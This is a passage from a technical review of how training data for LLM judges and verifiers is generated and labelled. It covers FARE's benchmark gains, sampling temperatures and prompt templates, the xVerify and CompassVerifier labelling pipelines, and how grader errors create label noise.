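| RM-Bench (pairs, one order) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| VerifyBench (reference-based) | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
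| VerifyBench-Hard (reference-based) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| ProcessBench (faulty steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 38.3 | 63.5 |

Both judges improved on every test, but the cold-start model is a weak baseline. The finished Qwen3-8B scored higher than FARE-8B on PPE Correctness (64.8), RM-Bench (79.9) and VerifyBench (94.0). FARE-8B beat it on the other five tests, including JudgeBench and VerifyBench-Hard, where Qwen3-8B scored 52.3 and 70.9.

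Comparisons with other models can be misleading about the effect of FARE's training. FARE-20B outperformed GPT-4o by 12.5 points on VerifyBench-Hard, but its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, was already 11 points ahead of GPT-4o. FARE-8B's gain of 5.8 points over its own starting model is better evidence that the training data improved reference-based verification.

The paper also reports no test of reference-free verification on its own. This omission is notable because reference-free verification is one of the tasks that generate-then-grade was meant to supply with examples, and the hardest one to learn from final answers.

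#### Gains from consistency

The pairwise gains are much larger on tests that score both orders. FARE-20B gained 4.9 to 15.3 points on the three tests of consistent accuracy, but only 2.7 and 0.6 on the two tests with a single fixed order. FARE-8B gained 7.4 to 20.7 points on the first three and 3.3 and 1.1 on the other two.

Part of the improvement may therefore come from judges changing their verdicts less often when the responses swap places. Xu and colleagues measured this separately and found that, across the five pairwise tests, the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 77.8 to 82.9 per cent for the 20B model, and from 72.6 to 82.3 per cent for the 8B model. The share rose steadily during training, and an earlier run that started from a different model showed the same trend. A more consistent judge is more useful, but a large number of pairwise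 examples might produce that consistency regardless of which generators wrote the responses. The tests also differ in subject, so the pattern does not prove that consistency explains the difference.

#### Gains from other parts of the data

The two largest gains for each model were on When2Call and ProcessBench, and neither is direct evidence for the multi-generator recipe. All of FARE's step-level examples, which train the skill that ProcessBench tests, came from existing datasets. Training to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones may have helped indirectly, but the results cannot show how much.

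When2Call tests whether a model can choose correctly between calling a tool, answering directly, asking a follow-up question and refusing. The training set includes both preference pairs from the project that created the test and the tool calls with inserted errors, and either could explain the gain.

#### GPT-4o in both training and testing

FARE improves substantially on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, the benchmarks whose examples are most like those that generate-then-grade produces. But GPT-4o, one of FARE's twelve generators, wrote the responses in both. The results therefore show how well FARE judges a familiar generator on new questions, and leave open whether training on twelve generators helps it judge an unfamiliar one.

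PPE Correctness comes closer to that test. Its responses come from weaker models such as Gemma-2-9B. That model is not in the training pool, although the related Gemma 3 12B is. FARE-20B gained 2.7 points on this benchmark and FARE-8B gained 3.3.

The JudgeBench result is also based on only 350 pairs from GPT-4o, so FARE-20B's gain of 4.9 points amounts to 17 pairs. Changing the prompt can have almost as large an effect. When Xu and colleagues had FARE-8B give its verdict without a critique, its JudgeBench score rose from 55.7 to 60.0.

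### Choosing among solutions to MATH problems

FARE tests its judge on reranking, in which the judge chooses among ten solutions to the same problem by comparing them in pairs. When FARE-20B reranked Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to MATH problems, accuracy rose from 24.7 per cent, the generator's score with one answer per problem, to 50.8 per cent. A perfect judge would have reached only 53.5 per cent, because some problems had no correct solution among the ten.

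Xu and colleagues also compared FARE-20B with gpt-oss-20B for four generators, with both models writing critiques under the same prompt. The next table gives the results for MATH and CHAMP, another set of competition mathematics problems. "Ceiling" is the score of a perfect judge.

| Generator | In FARE's training pool? | MATH: gpt-oss-20B | MATH: FARE-20B | MATH: ceiling | CHAMP: gpt-oss-20B | CHAMP: FARE-20B | CHAMP: ceiling |
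|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 29.8 | 49.9 | 53.5 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 51.1 | 64.7 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 61.6 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 74.8 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 70.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 85.6 |

On MATH, FARE-20B closed 85 and 76 per cent of the gap between gpt-oss-20B and the ceiling for the two generators in its training pool, and 79 and 67 per cent for the other two. The difference is small, so FARE shows little sign of depending on the exact models that wrote its training responses. But the other two generators are closely related to models in the pool, so this doesn't show how well FARE would judge responses from an unfamiliar model family.

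The choice of problems made a bigger difference than the choice of generator. The gains over gpt-oss-20B range from 8 to 20 points on MATH but from 1 to 7 on CHAMP, even though the ceilings left plenty of room for improvement. MATH is one of FARE's seed datasets and CHAMP is not. Singh and colleagues report that every judge they tested did at least somewhat worse on questions absent from its training data. Xu and colleagues tried to remove test questions from FARE's training data by matching word sequences, so FARE probably did not learn from the MATH test problems themselves, but it did learn from many problems of the same kind. The strong result on MATH may therefore come more from the seed questions than from the variety of generators.

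The smaller judge, FARE-8B, was less reliable than FARE-20B. Across six mathematics and programming tests with four generators each, FARE-8B's choices scored below the generator's single answer in 5 of 24 cases. FARE-20B's choices always scored higher than the single answer, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a point.

### Providing the reward in reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues also used FARE to reward Qwen2.5-7B-Base during reinforcement learning on questions in mathematics, chemistry and other subjects. Qwen wrote eight responses to each question, and FARE compared them with the known answer. A correct response earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 if its length differed from that of the known answer. A response earned −0.5 if no answer could be extracted from it.

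With FARE-20B as the verifier, the model's average over six reasoning tests rose from 34.3 to 45.2. The paper's summary reports a relative improvement of up to 14.1 per cent over a string-matching verifier, which implies that the string-matching run reached about 39.6, or 5.6 points less. FARE-20B also beat General-Verifier, another trained verifier, by a relative 9.4 per cent, or about 4 points, even though General-Verifier was trained on data from the same source as the questions.

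This is good evidence that a capable language model provides better rewards than string matching. It is less clear whether FARE's training data made the difference, because the team reports no run with the original gpt-oss-20B as the verifier. That model scored within 1.5 points of FARE-20B on VerifyBench-Hard, which tests the same skill, so using it as the verifier might have produced most of the gain.

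### What the ablations varied

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method and measures the effect. Xu and colleagues report ablations of three parts of FARE's training.

- **Examples without critiques.** They varied the share from 30 to 70 per cent. For the 20B model, the average over the pairwise tests moved between 70.8 and 72.6, with no clear trend.
- **The order of the examples.** Starting with the easiest examples in each batch raised FARE-8B's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0, but lowered its pairwise average slightly, from 61.5 to 61.1.
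- **The reasoning that gpt-oss-20B writes before its reply.** Removing it from the examples that had no critique raised the pairwise average from 67.8 to 69.8.

None of these experiments changed the generators, temperatures or templates, and none left out the generate-then-grade data. The benefit of mixing twelve generators in FARE is therefore still an assumption, though a reasonable one. Testing it would require training at least two judges with the same seed questions, number of examples and training loop, one on responses from a single generator and the other on responses from all twelve. Both would then judge responses from a model family outside the pool. Their scores would need to differ by more than a point or two to mean much, because FARE-20B's pairwise average moved by that amount when the team changed only the share of examples without critiques.

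## Sample counts, temperatures and prompt templates across published recipes

FARE's developers sampled up to 20 responses per question at several temperatures, using a randomly chosen prompt template, and did not report testing these settings. Other teams have sampled as few as two or as many as 100 responses per question, and have used a single temperature or a mix of five.

### How temperature changes a response

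A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible next token. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature changes how often the model picks one of the less likely tokens, but not how the tokens rank.

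These small differences add up over a long response. Suppose that at temperature 1, the expected token at each position in a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. The model would then depart from the expected token about twice per solution. At temperature 0.5 it would do so about once in 50 solutions, and at 1.5 about nine times per solution. Real probabilities vary from token to token, and many departures only change the wording, but the example helps explain why responses can go from nearly identical to incoherent within a fairly narrow range of temperatures. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) sampled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3, and a reward model scored the responses lower as the temperature rose.

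The formula does not apply at temperature 0, where repeated samples are nearly identical. Variety then has to come from other generators or templates. For example, twelve generators with three templates each could give up to 36 different responses to a question.

### How many responses a question needs

A question supplies pairs only if its responses have mixed outcomes, with at least one correct and one incorrect. For *n* independent responses at pass rate *p*, the first section gave the probability of this, which is 1 minus the chances that all are correct or all are incorrect:

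1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Pass rate on the question | 4 responses | 8 responses | 20 responses | Responses needed for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | almost 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 230 |

A strong generator therefore needs many more responses or harder questions. Replacing questions it solves 99 per cent of the time with ones it solves 90 per cent of the time helps about as much as sampling ten times as many responses. The formula is symmetrical, so a weak generator with a pass rate of 10 per cent has the same difficulty as a strong one with a pass rate of 90 per cent.

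Pooling generators can produce mixed outcomes, meaning both correct and incorrect responses, on a question that one generator almost always solves. Suppose generator A has a pass rate of 0.99 on a question and generator B has 0.5. Four responses from A have a 4 per cent chance of mixed outcomes, while two from each generator have a chance of 1 − (0.99² × 0.5²) − (0.01² × 0.5²), or about 75 per cent. However, nearly all the incorrect responses come from B, so a judge might learn to recognise B's style, a risk covered in a later section. If the developer forms pairs only within a generator, as Singh and colleagues do, the chance of getting a pair falls to about 51 per cent, and almost every pair comes from B.

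The pass rate determines the balance of labels in verification examples. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained a verifier on solutions sampled at temperature 1.0, without rebalancing the correct and incorrect ones. With a pass rate of 0.9, this gives nine correct examples for every incorrect one.

### The settings that developers chose

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained judges to check each step of a mathematical solution. Their single generator, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems at temperature 0.7. They chose that temperature to encourage different approaches while keeping the solutions coherent.

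ScalePRM labels solutions without using known answers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct. The judge then trains on one of the checks that agrees with the majority on every step. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds faulty steps, this judge scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for a judge trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks by a model that could see the known answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer led the checking model to accept faulty steps in solutions with a correct final answer and to reject sound steps in solutions with a wrong one. They also labelled 788 steps themselves and agreed with the majority vote on 89 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent for single checks.

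The advantage over known answers is only 1.1 points, and the team does not report combining the two methods by running 16 checks with the answer in view. Their results suggest that step-level judges depend less on having both correct and incorrect solutions to a question, because one flawed solution usually contains both correct and incorrect steps. The final dataset kept about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions, so the team cannot have dropped many questions for lacking that mix.

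NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* is a worked example for developers who use the company's Nemotron tools. One model, Nemotron 3 Nano, answers each prompt twice with the same template, once at temperature 0.9 and once at 0.3, to produce two clearly distinct responses. It then picks the more helpful and correct one. The resulting pairs are meant for training a model that writes responses, but they could also train a reward model. The judging prompt always lists the response from temperature 0.9 first, so if the judge favours the first position, it will also favour the higher temperature.

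NVIDIA suggests a wider temperature gap if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results. When the labels come from known answers, a gap may not help. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.9 at the low temperature and 0.8 at the high one. Sampling one response at each temperature gives one correct and one incorrect response 26 per cent of the time, while sampling two at the high temperature does so 32 per cent of the time. The gap also makes temperature predictive of the label, since the low-temperature response is correct in 69 per cent of the pairs with one correct response.

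*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), which is about safety preferences rather than correct answers, uses six generators. Each writes one response, and the method forms all 15 possible pairs, so every pair compares two different generators. The temperature is 0.6 and top-p is 0.9, "to ensure the diversity" of the responses. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the first two tokens already total 0.91, so a top-p of 0.9 would exclude the third. Both settings make a generator's responses less varied than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would, so most of the diversity must come from using six generators.

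*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining recipe in the table below, which trains a small verifier, LiLaVe, on solutions sampled at five temperatures. The recipe uses about 5,000 solutions to 1,000 questions for each dataset, which implies one solution per question at each temperature.

| Recipe | Responses per question | Generators | Temperature | Source of labels | Stated reason |
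|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE (Xu and colleagues) | up to 20 | 12 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and others | known answers | diversity |
| ScalePRM (Rahman and colleagues) | 8 | 1 | 0.7 | 16 checks by a larger model | varied approaches, coherent solutions |
| Nemotron recipe (NVIDIA) | 2 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | the generator acting as judge | distinct responses |
| *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | safety rules | diversity |
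| LiLaVe (Piotrowski and colleagues) | 5 | 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 | known answers | diversity, and a temperature experiment |

The developers give much the same reason, diversity, for quite different settings. A developer cannot use that goal alone to choose between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, or to decide whether eight responses are enough.

### Measuring diversity

Developers rarely measure the diversity of their data directly. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of generated data only measure how well a model performs after training on it.

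For questions with known answers, the simplest measure is the number of distinct final answers. The six responses to the bakery question in the first section gave four (67, 77, 34 and 59). A generator that always made the same mistake would give at most two, no matter how many responses it wrote. This measure is easy to compute, but it is of little use for yes-or-no questions, and it ignores the reasoning. For example, responses A1 and B1 both ended in 67, although B1 contained two mistakes.

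Other measures compare the text of the responses. The survey lists several, including the type-token ratio, which divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) subtracts from 1 the Self-BLEU score, which measures how much the word sequences in each response overlap with those in the others. *BARE* (2025) converts texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and reports the average similarity between them at different sampling temperatures.

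Such measures can mislead developers about what a judge will learn. A1 read "18 × 7 = 126, and 126 − 59 = 67", and B2 was identical except that it ended in 77. A measure of word overlap would rate these two as almost the same, and A1 and A2 as more different because A2 describes the same calculation in other words. But A1 and B2 make a good training pair because the judge can tell them apart only by checking the subtraction. A developer may therefore want varied text across the dataset but similar text within each pair.

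Differences in approach between responses are harder to measure. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) define strategic diversity as substantial differences in how responses tackle a problem. They argue that a higher temperature changes individual tokens without necessarily changing the approach.

A solver could also approach the bakery question without multiplying first, by noticing that 59 rolls are three trays and five rolls. That leaves four trays minus five rolls, or 72 − 5 = 67. A solver who added the 5 by mistake would get 77, the same wrong answer as B2 but from a different error. Counting final answers would miss this difference, and a measure of word overlap could not tell a different error from a change of wording.

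Detecting such differences requires a person or a model to compare the reasoning. Gurung and colleagues cite earlier work that uses a calibrated LLM judge to assess how much correct solutions differ in strategy. Data for a judge model also needs varied incorrect solutions, which that measure does not cover.

### Experiments with temperature

Piotrowski and colleagues tested how the temperature of the training data affects their verifier, LiLaVe. Its input is the generator's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, rather than the response text that an LLM judge reads. A set of decision trees then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

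The team used Llama 3.1 8B to generate solutions to GSM8K questions at five temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1), sampling eight solutions per question at every temperature except 0. They trained each classifier on solutions from one temperature and tested it on solutions from each of the five. For each of the 25 combinations of training and test temperature, they averaged the AUC of 16 classifiers, which used hidden states from different layers and tokens. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5.

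AUC increased with the temperature of the training solutions and with that of the test solutions. The team suggests that a higher training temperature gives more varied examples and more questions with both correct and incorrect solutions. Under the mixed-outcome formula, if a higher temperature lowered the pass rate on a question from 0.95 to 0.85, the chance of mixed outcomes among eight solutions would rise from 34 to 73 per cent.

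The researchers suspect that errors in solutions sampled at high temperature are easier to detect, which would make those solutions an easier test. An easier test raises AUC even if the verifier is no better, so the effect of the training data can be seen only by comparing verifiers at the same test temperature. The classifiers trained on solutions sampled at temperature 0 were also at a disadvantage because they had fewer solutions to learn from.

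The team concluded that higher temperatures helped, and trained the final LiLaVe on a mix of temperatures so that it would work across a range of them. But each classifier in the experiment was trained on samples from a single temperature, so the results are better evidence for high temperatures than for mixed ones.

Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found a negligible difference between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from avoiding very low temperatures. They also concern different kinds of verifier, and a pattern in LiLaVe's hidden states might not appear in a judge that reads only text.

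The LiLaVe paper also compares two LLM verifiers trained from Llama 3.1 8B, one on solutions from Mistral-7B and the other on solutions from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B. When judging Llama's solutions, the verifier trained on Mistral data had an AUC of 0.81 on GSM8K and 0.79 on a 500-problem subset of MATH, while the one trained on DeepSeekMath data had 0.88 and 0.90. The generator may explain much of this difference, although the two training sets could also differ in other ways. LiLaVe itself reached 0.86 and 0.88 with about 5,000 examples per dataset, while each LLM verifier had more than 250,000.

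Two further studies varied the sampling temperature of the candidates being judged rather than of the judge's training data. In *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a verifier chose among 25 plans sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.1. Performance peaked at an intermediate temperature, and the plans at 0.2 had too little variety. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much Qwen-1.5 models improve when they check their own solutions to GSM8K problems. The improvement was smaller at temperature 0.5, which the paper attributes to less diverse solutions. But the temperature of the checks changed too, so either change could be the cause.

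### What a prompt template changes

The recipes differ in how much their templates prescribe. ScalePRM's template requires numbered steps, an explanation of each step, and the answer on a separate last line. The judge would have nothing to check without visible steps. The Nemotron template contains only an instruction to answer the user's question, with no requirements for length or layout. Piotrowski and colleagues put eight worked examples before each GSM8K question and four before each MATH question, which encourages the generator to copy the examples' layout.

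A template can also change the pass rate. A model that has to answer immediately will usually fail more multi-step problems than one that can work through them first, so requiring immediate answers could produce more incorrect responses from a strong generator. But a reference-free verifier would then have no working to check, and would have to solve the problem itself.

Some prompts explicitly instruct the model to vary its responses. *SIMPLEMIX* prompts the model for another response that differs from all the previous ones, for example in tone, formality, strategy or conciseness. On a maths problem, a change of strategy is more likely to produce a new kind of mistake than a change of tone. Because the responses depend on one another, the mixed-outcome formula no longer applies exactly.

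Gurung and colleagues compared prompting for different strategies against raising the temperature, though they were training models to solve problems rather than judge solutions. In one prompting method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lists several approaches to a problem and estimates a probability for each. In the other, called GROOT, it builds a tree of decisions and follows different paths through it. Each approach then goes into a separate prompt as an instruction for writing a full solution.

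The team applied these methods to programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They then trained the model on the correct solutions and measured what share of similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks it solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training data | Solved within eight attempts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.9 |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 1.1 |
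| 4 ordinary samples at temperature 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8 |
| 4 samples from GROOT | 6.7 |
| 4 samples from listed approaches | 7.6 |

The strategy prompts also produced more correct solutions than ordinary sampling, which might have explained the gains. To test this, the team trained models on only the incorrect solutions from each method. The models still solved 5.0 per cent of the problems with GROOT and 5.4 per cent with listed approaches, so most of the benefit did not depend on correct solutions.

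Temperature had a much larger effect in the team's other task, planning the next passage of a story. With ordinary sampling of 16 plans per passage, raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the number of passages (out of 6,295) with at least one plan above the lowest quality threshold from 1,921 to 5,326. The two strategy prompts at the default temperature raised it to only 2,775 and 2,835. The best way to get useful variety may depend on the task.

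A verifier trained on solutions with several different approaches might learn to catch more kinds of error, but this experiment did not train one. Among the judge recipes in the table, FARE's random templates come closest to this idea, but their wording is unpublished, so they might vary the approach or only the answer format. The FARE, ScalePRM and LiLaVe papers do not compare judges whose training data differ only in the template. Developers currently choose templates by convention and to fit the input the grader or judge needs.

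## xVerify and CompassVerifier: how labels are made and where they go wrong

A grader has to recognise the same answer in every form that the generators and templates produce. When it fails, a wrong label enters the training data. Label noise, the share of examples with a wrong label, depends on the grader, the questions and the strength of the generators.

xVerify (April 2025) and CompassVerifier (August 2025) are reference-based verifiers that specialise in this kind of grading. Their developers trained them on responses from many generators under many prompts, and first had to label those responses by other means.

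### xVerify: GPT-4o labels with selective human checks

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 generators on 24 datasets, mostly in English and Chinese. The questions cover multiple choice, maths, short answers such as names and dates, and classification, such as whether a product review is positive. The eight prompt templates differ in whether they include five worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, and prescribe the wording of the final answer. The resulting dataset is called VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning).

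The training set contains 36,941 of these responses, drawn from 15 generators and 17 datasets. GPT-4o graded each response twice, with a different prompt each time. People then checked the harder maths problems and any responses where the two verdicts differed. The remaining training labels come from GPT-4o alone. People checked every label in the two evaluation sets. The work took eight annotators three weeks.

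The evaluation sets allow a rough estimate of how many unchecked training labels are wrong. On the main test set, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning agreed with the final labels on 97.2 per cent of multiple-choice responses, 95.9 per cent of maths responses, 96.6 per cent of short answers and 99.4 per cent of classifications. This suggests that 1 to 4 per cent of the training labels are wrong, or somewhat fewer, because two GPT-4o verdicts had to agree and people checked the harder maths.

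The annotators' guidelines cover some awkward cases. If a response to a multiple-choice question gives one option's letter and another's text, annotators judge it by the text. They mark a response incorrect if it keeps changing its answer without settling on one, or if it is irrelevant but happens to contain the right answer. The rule on irrelevant responses is stricter than a string match, but it would not catch B1 in the bakery example, which is relevant and reaches 67 through two mistakes.

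The team then added more answer forms to the data. They renumbered multiple-choice options, had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical reference answer, and reworded the sentence with the final answer in more than 1,000 ways. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. They used it to fine-tune 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### xVerify on unseen material

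The main test set has the same generators and datasets as the training set. The generalisation set uses seven new datasets and all 19 generators, four of them new. The table compares two xVerify models with GPT-4o and with Math-Verify, the program that checks mathematical equivalence. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) and recall (the share of correct responses that the grader accepts). All figures are percentages.

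| Grader | Accuracy: test | Accuracy: generalisation | Maths accuracy: test | Maths accuracy: generalisation | Maths F1: test | Maths F1: generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 65.9 | 55.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 82.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 97.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 88.3 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | 96.9 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 80.0 |
| xVerify, 32 billion | 97.4 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 90.1 |

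Overall accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points for xVerify, but maths F1 fell by 6 to 14 points. Part of that fall comes from the mix of responses. F1 ignores correct rejections, so the same number of errors lowers it more when fewer responses are correct. If *e* is the share of wrong verdicts, the share of all responses that a grader rightly accepts is

*e* × F1 / [2(1 − F1)].

The 32-billion-parameter model rightly accepted 43 per cent of the maths responses in the test set but only 20 per cent in the generalisation set, so correct responses were much rarer in the second. The smallest model did get worse, though. It rightly accepted only 16 per cent of the maths responses in the generalisation set, so it must have missed at least about a fifth of the correct ones.

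These results mainly measure generalisation to new questions, because the four new generators wrote only 1,225 of the 6,468 examples in the generalisation set, and Chen and colleagues do not score those examples separately.

### CompassVerifier: training on what weaker judges dispute

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, began with a larger pool, 1.32 million responses from 53 models to questions from 16 benchmarks. They used judges of increasing strength to find the responses worth keeping:

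1. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each gave a verdict without writing any reasoning. On three maths datasets, Math-Verify gave a fourth. If all the verdicts agreed, the team discarded the response as too easy.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the remaining responses step by step under several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data.
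3. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute. After further filtering, these became VerifierBench, a test set of 2,817 examples.

The second step left 54,420 training examples, about 4 per cent of the pool. Their labels are judgments on which DeepSeek-V3 agreed with itself across prompts, so any mistake it makes under every prompt becomes a training label. Experts checked 5,000 labelled examples for such mistakes and recorded why judges had gone wrong.

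Most of the disputed responses turned out to be incorrect, which suggests that language models lean towards accepting answers. Some, such as truncated or endlessly repetitive ones, fitted neither label, so the team added a third, "invalid", which also covers flawed questions and incomplete reference answers.

The experts' notes show that correctness can depend on the wording of the question. One question has the reference answer 2√2, and a response of √8 is correct because the question requires only a value. If it had required a simplified expression, √8 would be wrong, although a program that tests equality would accept it. In another example, the task was to sort 17 words alphabetically, and the response put "octennial" before "ocean". The response is labeled incorrect even though the other 15 words are in the right places.

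#### Three kinds of added data

The team extended the training set in three ways.

- *Formulas.* DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in one to three equivalent forms, for instance as a fraction instead of a decimal. An algebra program checked that they were equivalent, and experts reviewed some of them. This added 18,118 examples.
- *Known errors.* The team grouped the experts' notes into more than 20 types of error and wrote 34 templates from them. DeepSeek-V3 used the templates to produce 24,294 examples of responses that judges tend to misgrade.
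- *Prompts.* DeepSeek-V3 reworded the grading instructions, so that the verifier would not depend on one version. The team also cut parts out of long reasoning passages in the responses.

They tested the first two on the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier, with these results on VerifierBench:

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base set | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Base set and formulas | 86.7 | 82.8 |
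| Base set and known errors | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| Base set and both | 87.5 | 83.4 |

The two additions give gains of 2.7 and 2.4 points separately but only 3.5 together, so they partly fix the same mistakes. They also enlarged the training set, by 33 and 45 per cent respectively. Without a run that adds the same number of ordinary examples, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the additions' content rather than the larger training set.

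The evidence that varied prompts help is indirect. On the hard set of another benchmark, VerifyBench, CompassVerifier's 7-billion-parameter model stayed above 86 per cent accuracy with that benchmark's own prompt, while xVerify failed to follow the unfamiliar instructions at all. But CompassVerifier's F1 fell from 79.0 with its usual prompt to 73.3 with VerifyBench's, so it still depended somewhat on the wording.

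On VerifierBench, the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 87.5 per cent, ahead of GPT-4.1 (81.1), xVerify (79 to 81) and DeepSeek-V3 (79.1). The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is unfair because the test consists largely of responses on which that model gave inconsistent judgements. xVerify was not used to choose the examples, so its result is more informative. Its maths F1 was 43 to 48, far below the 80 to 90 on its own generalisation set. Hard cases explain part of the difference, but a developer would want a specialised grader for those cases.

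Neither team retrained its verifier on responses from fewer generators, so these projects do not show what the variety of generators contributed.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A grader can mark a correct response incorrect because it does not recognise the form of the answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the known answer to a probability question was 448/15625, and a rule-based grader rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly equal. Out of 500 responses to MATH problems, this grader wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of such rejections is ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, as in "67 rolls" for the bakery question.

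*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how the problem varies with the type of answer. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The responses come from 22 models, and at least two people checked every label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Type of answer | Math-Verify | GPT-4o | CompassVerifier, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
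| Algebraic expression | 75.6 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| Multiple choice | 55.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| Text | 51.6 | 90.8 | 88.4 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that a grader accepts. If Math-Verify rejected every incorrect response, its true positive rate would be about 71 per cent for numbers, 51 for expressions, 10 for multiple choice and 3 for text. Math-Verify is a tool for mathematics, so the low rates for multiple choice and text mostly reflect its use on seed questions that it does not suit.

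Published scores for Math-Verify on this benchmark disagree. Xu and colleagues report 45.9 per cent on the main set and 32.5 on the hard set in the FARE paper, while Yan and colleagues report 67.0 and 76.0. Both papers give identical scores for GPT-4o, so the difference probably lies in how Math-Verify was run or scored. The hard set has 291 correct and 709 incorrect responses, and a score of 32.5 per cent means 675 errors. Even if Math-Verify rejected every correct response, at least 384 of those errors must be on incorrect responses. Perhaps the scoring counted an error whenever the program could not read an answer. The higher hard-set score of 76.0 is only 5.1 points above what a grader would get by rejecting every response.

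#### Why strong generators make it worse

Suppose a grader rejects 10 per cent of correct responses and accepts 1 per cent of incorrect ones. At a pass rate of *p*, the share of "incorrect" labels that are false is

0.10*p* / [0.10*p* + 0.99(1 − *p*)].

A weak generator with a pass rate of 0.2 writes 200 correct responses in every 1,000. The grader rejects 20 of these and 792 of the 800 incorrect ones, so about 2.5 per cent of the "incorrect" labels are false. For a strong generator with a pass rate of 0.9, the grader rejects 90 correct responses and 99 incorrect ones, so about 48 per cent of the "incorrect" labels are false. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but the strong generator produces many more correct responses to reject and far fewer incorrect ones. In practice, the grader may also be less accurate on a strong generator's responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness*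 (2025) reports that rule-based graders reject correct answers especially often when a strong model writes them.

Keeping only questions with mixed outcomes can concentrate these errors. Suppose a generator writes eight responses to a question, all correct, and the grader independently rejects each with a probability of 10 per cent. There is a 57 per cent chance that the grader marks at least one incorrect. The question then passes the filter, although both responses in every pair it supplies are correct.

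Real rejections are not independent, because each generator tends to write answers in its own way. If one generator writes probabilities as decimals and another as fractions, an exact-match grader may reject every answer from the first and none from the second. A judge trained on the resulting pairs could learn to prefer fractions.

### Wrong arguments that reach the right answer

The opposite error is to label a response correct when its reasoning is wrong. This is most common when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a generator solves 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, inventing an argument for each guess. Half the guesses are right, so 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of its answers are correct, and a quarter of the responses labelled correct are guesses.

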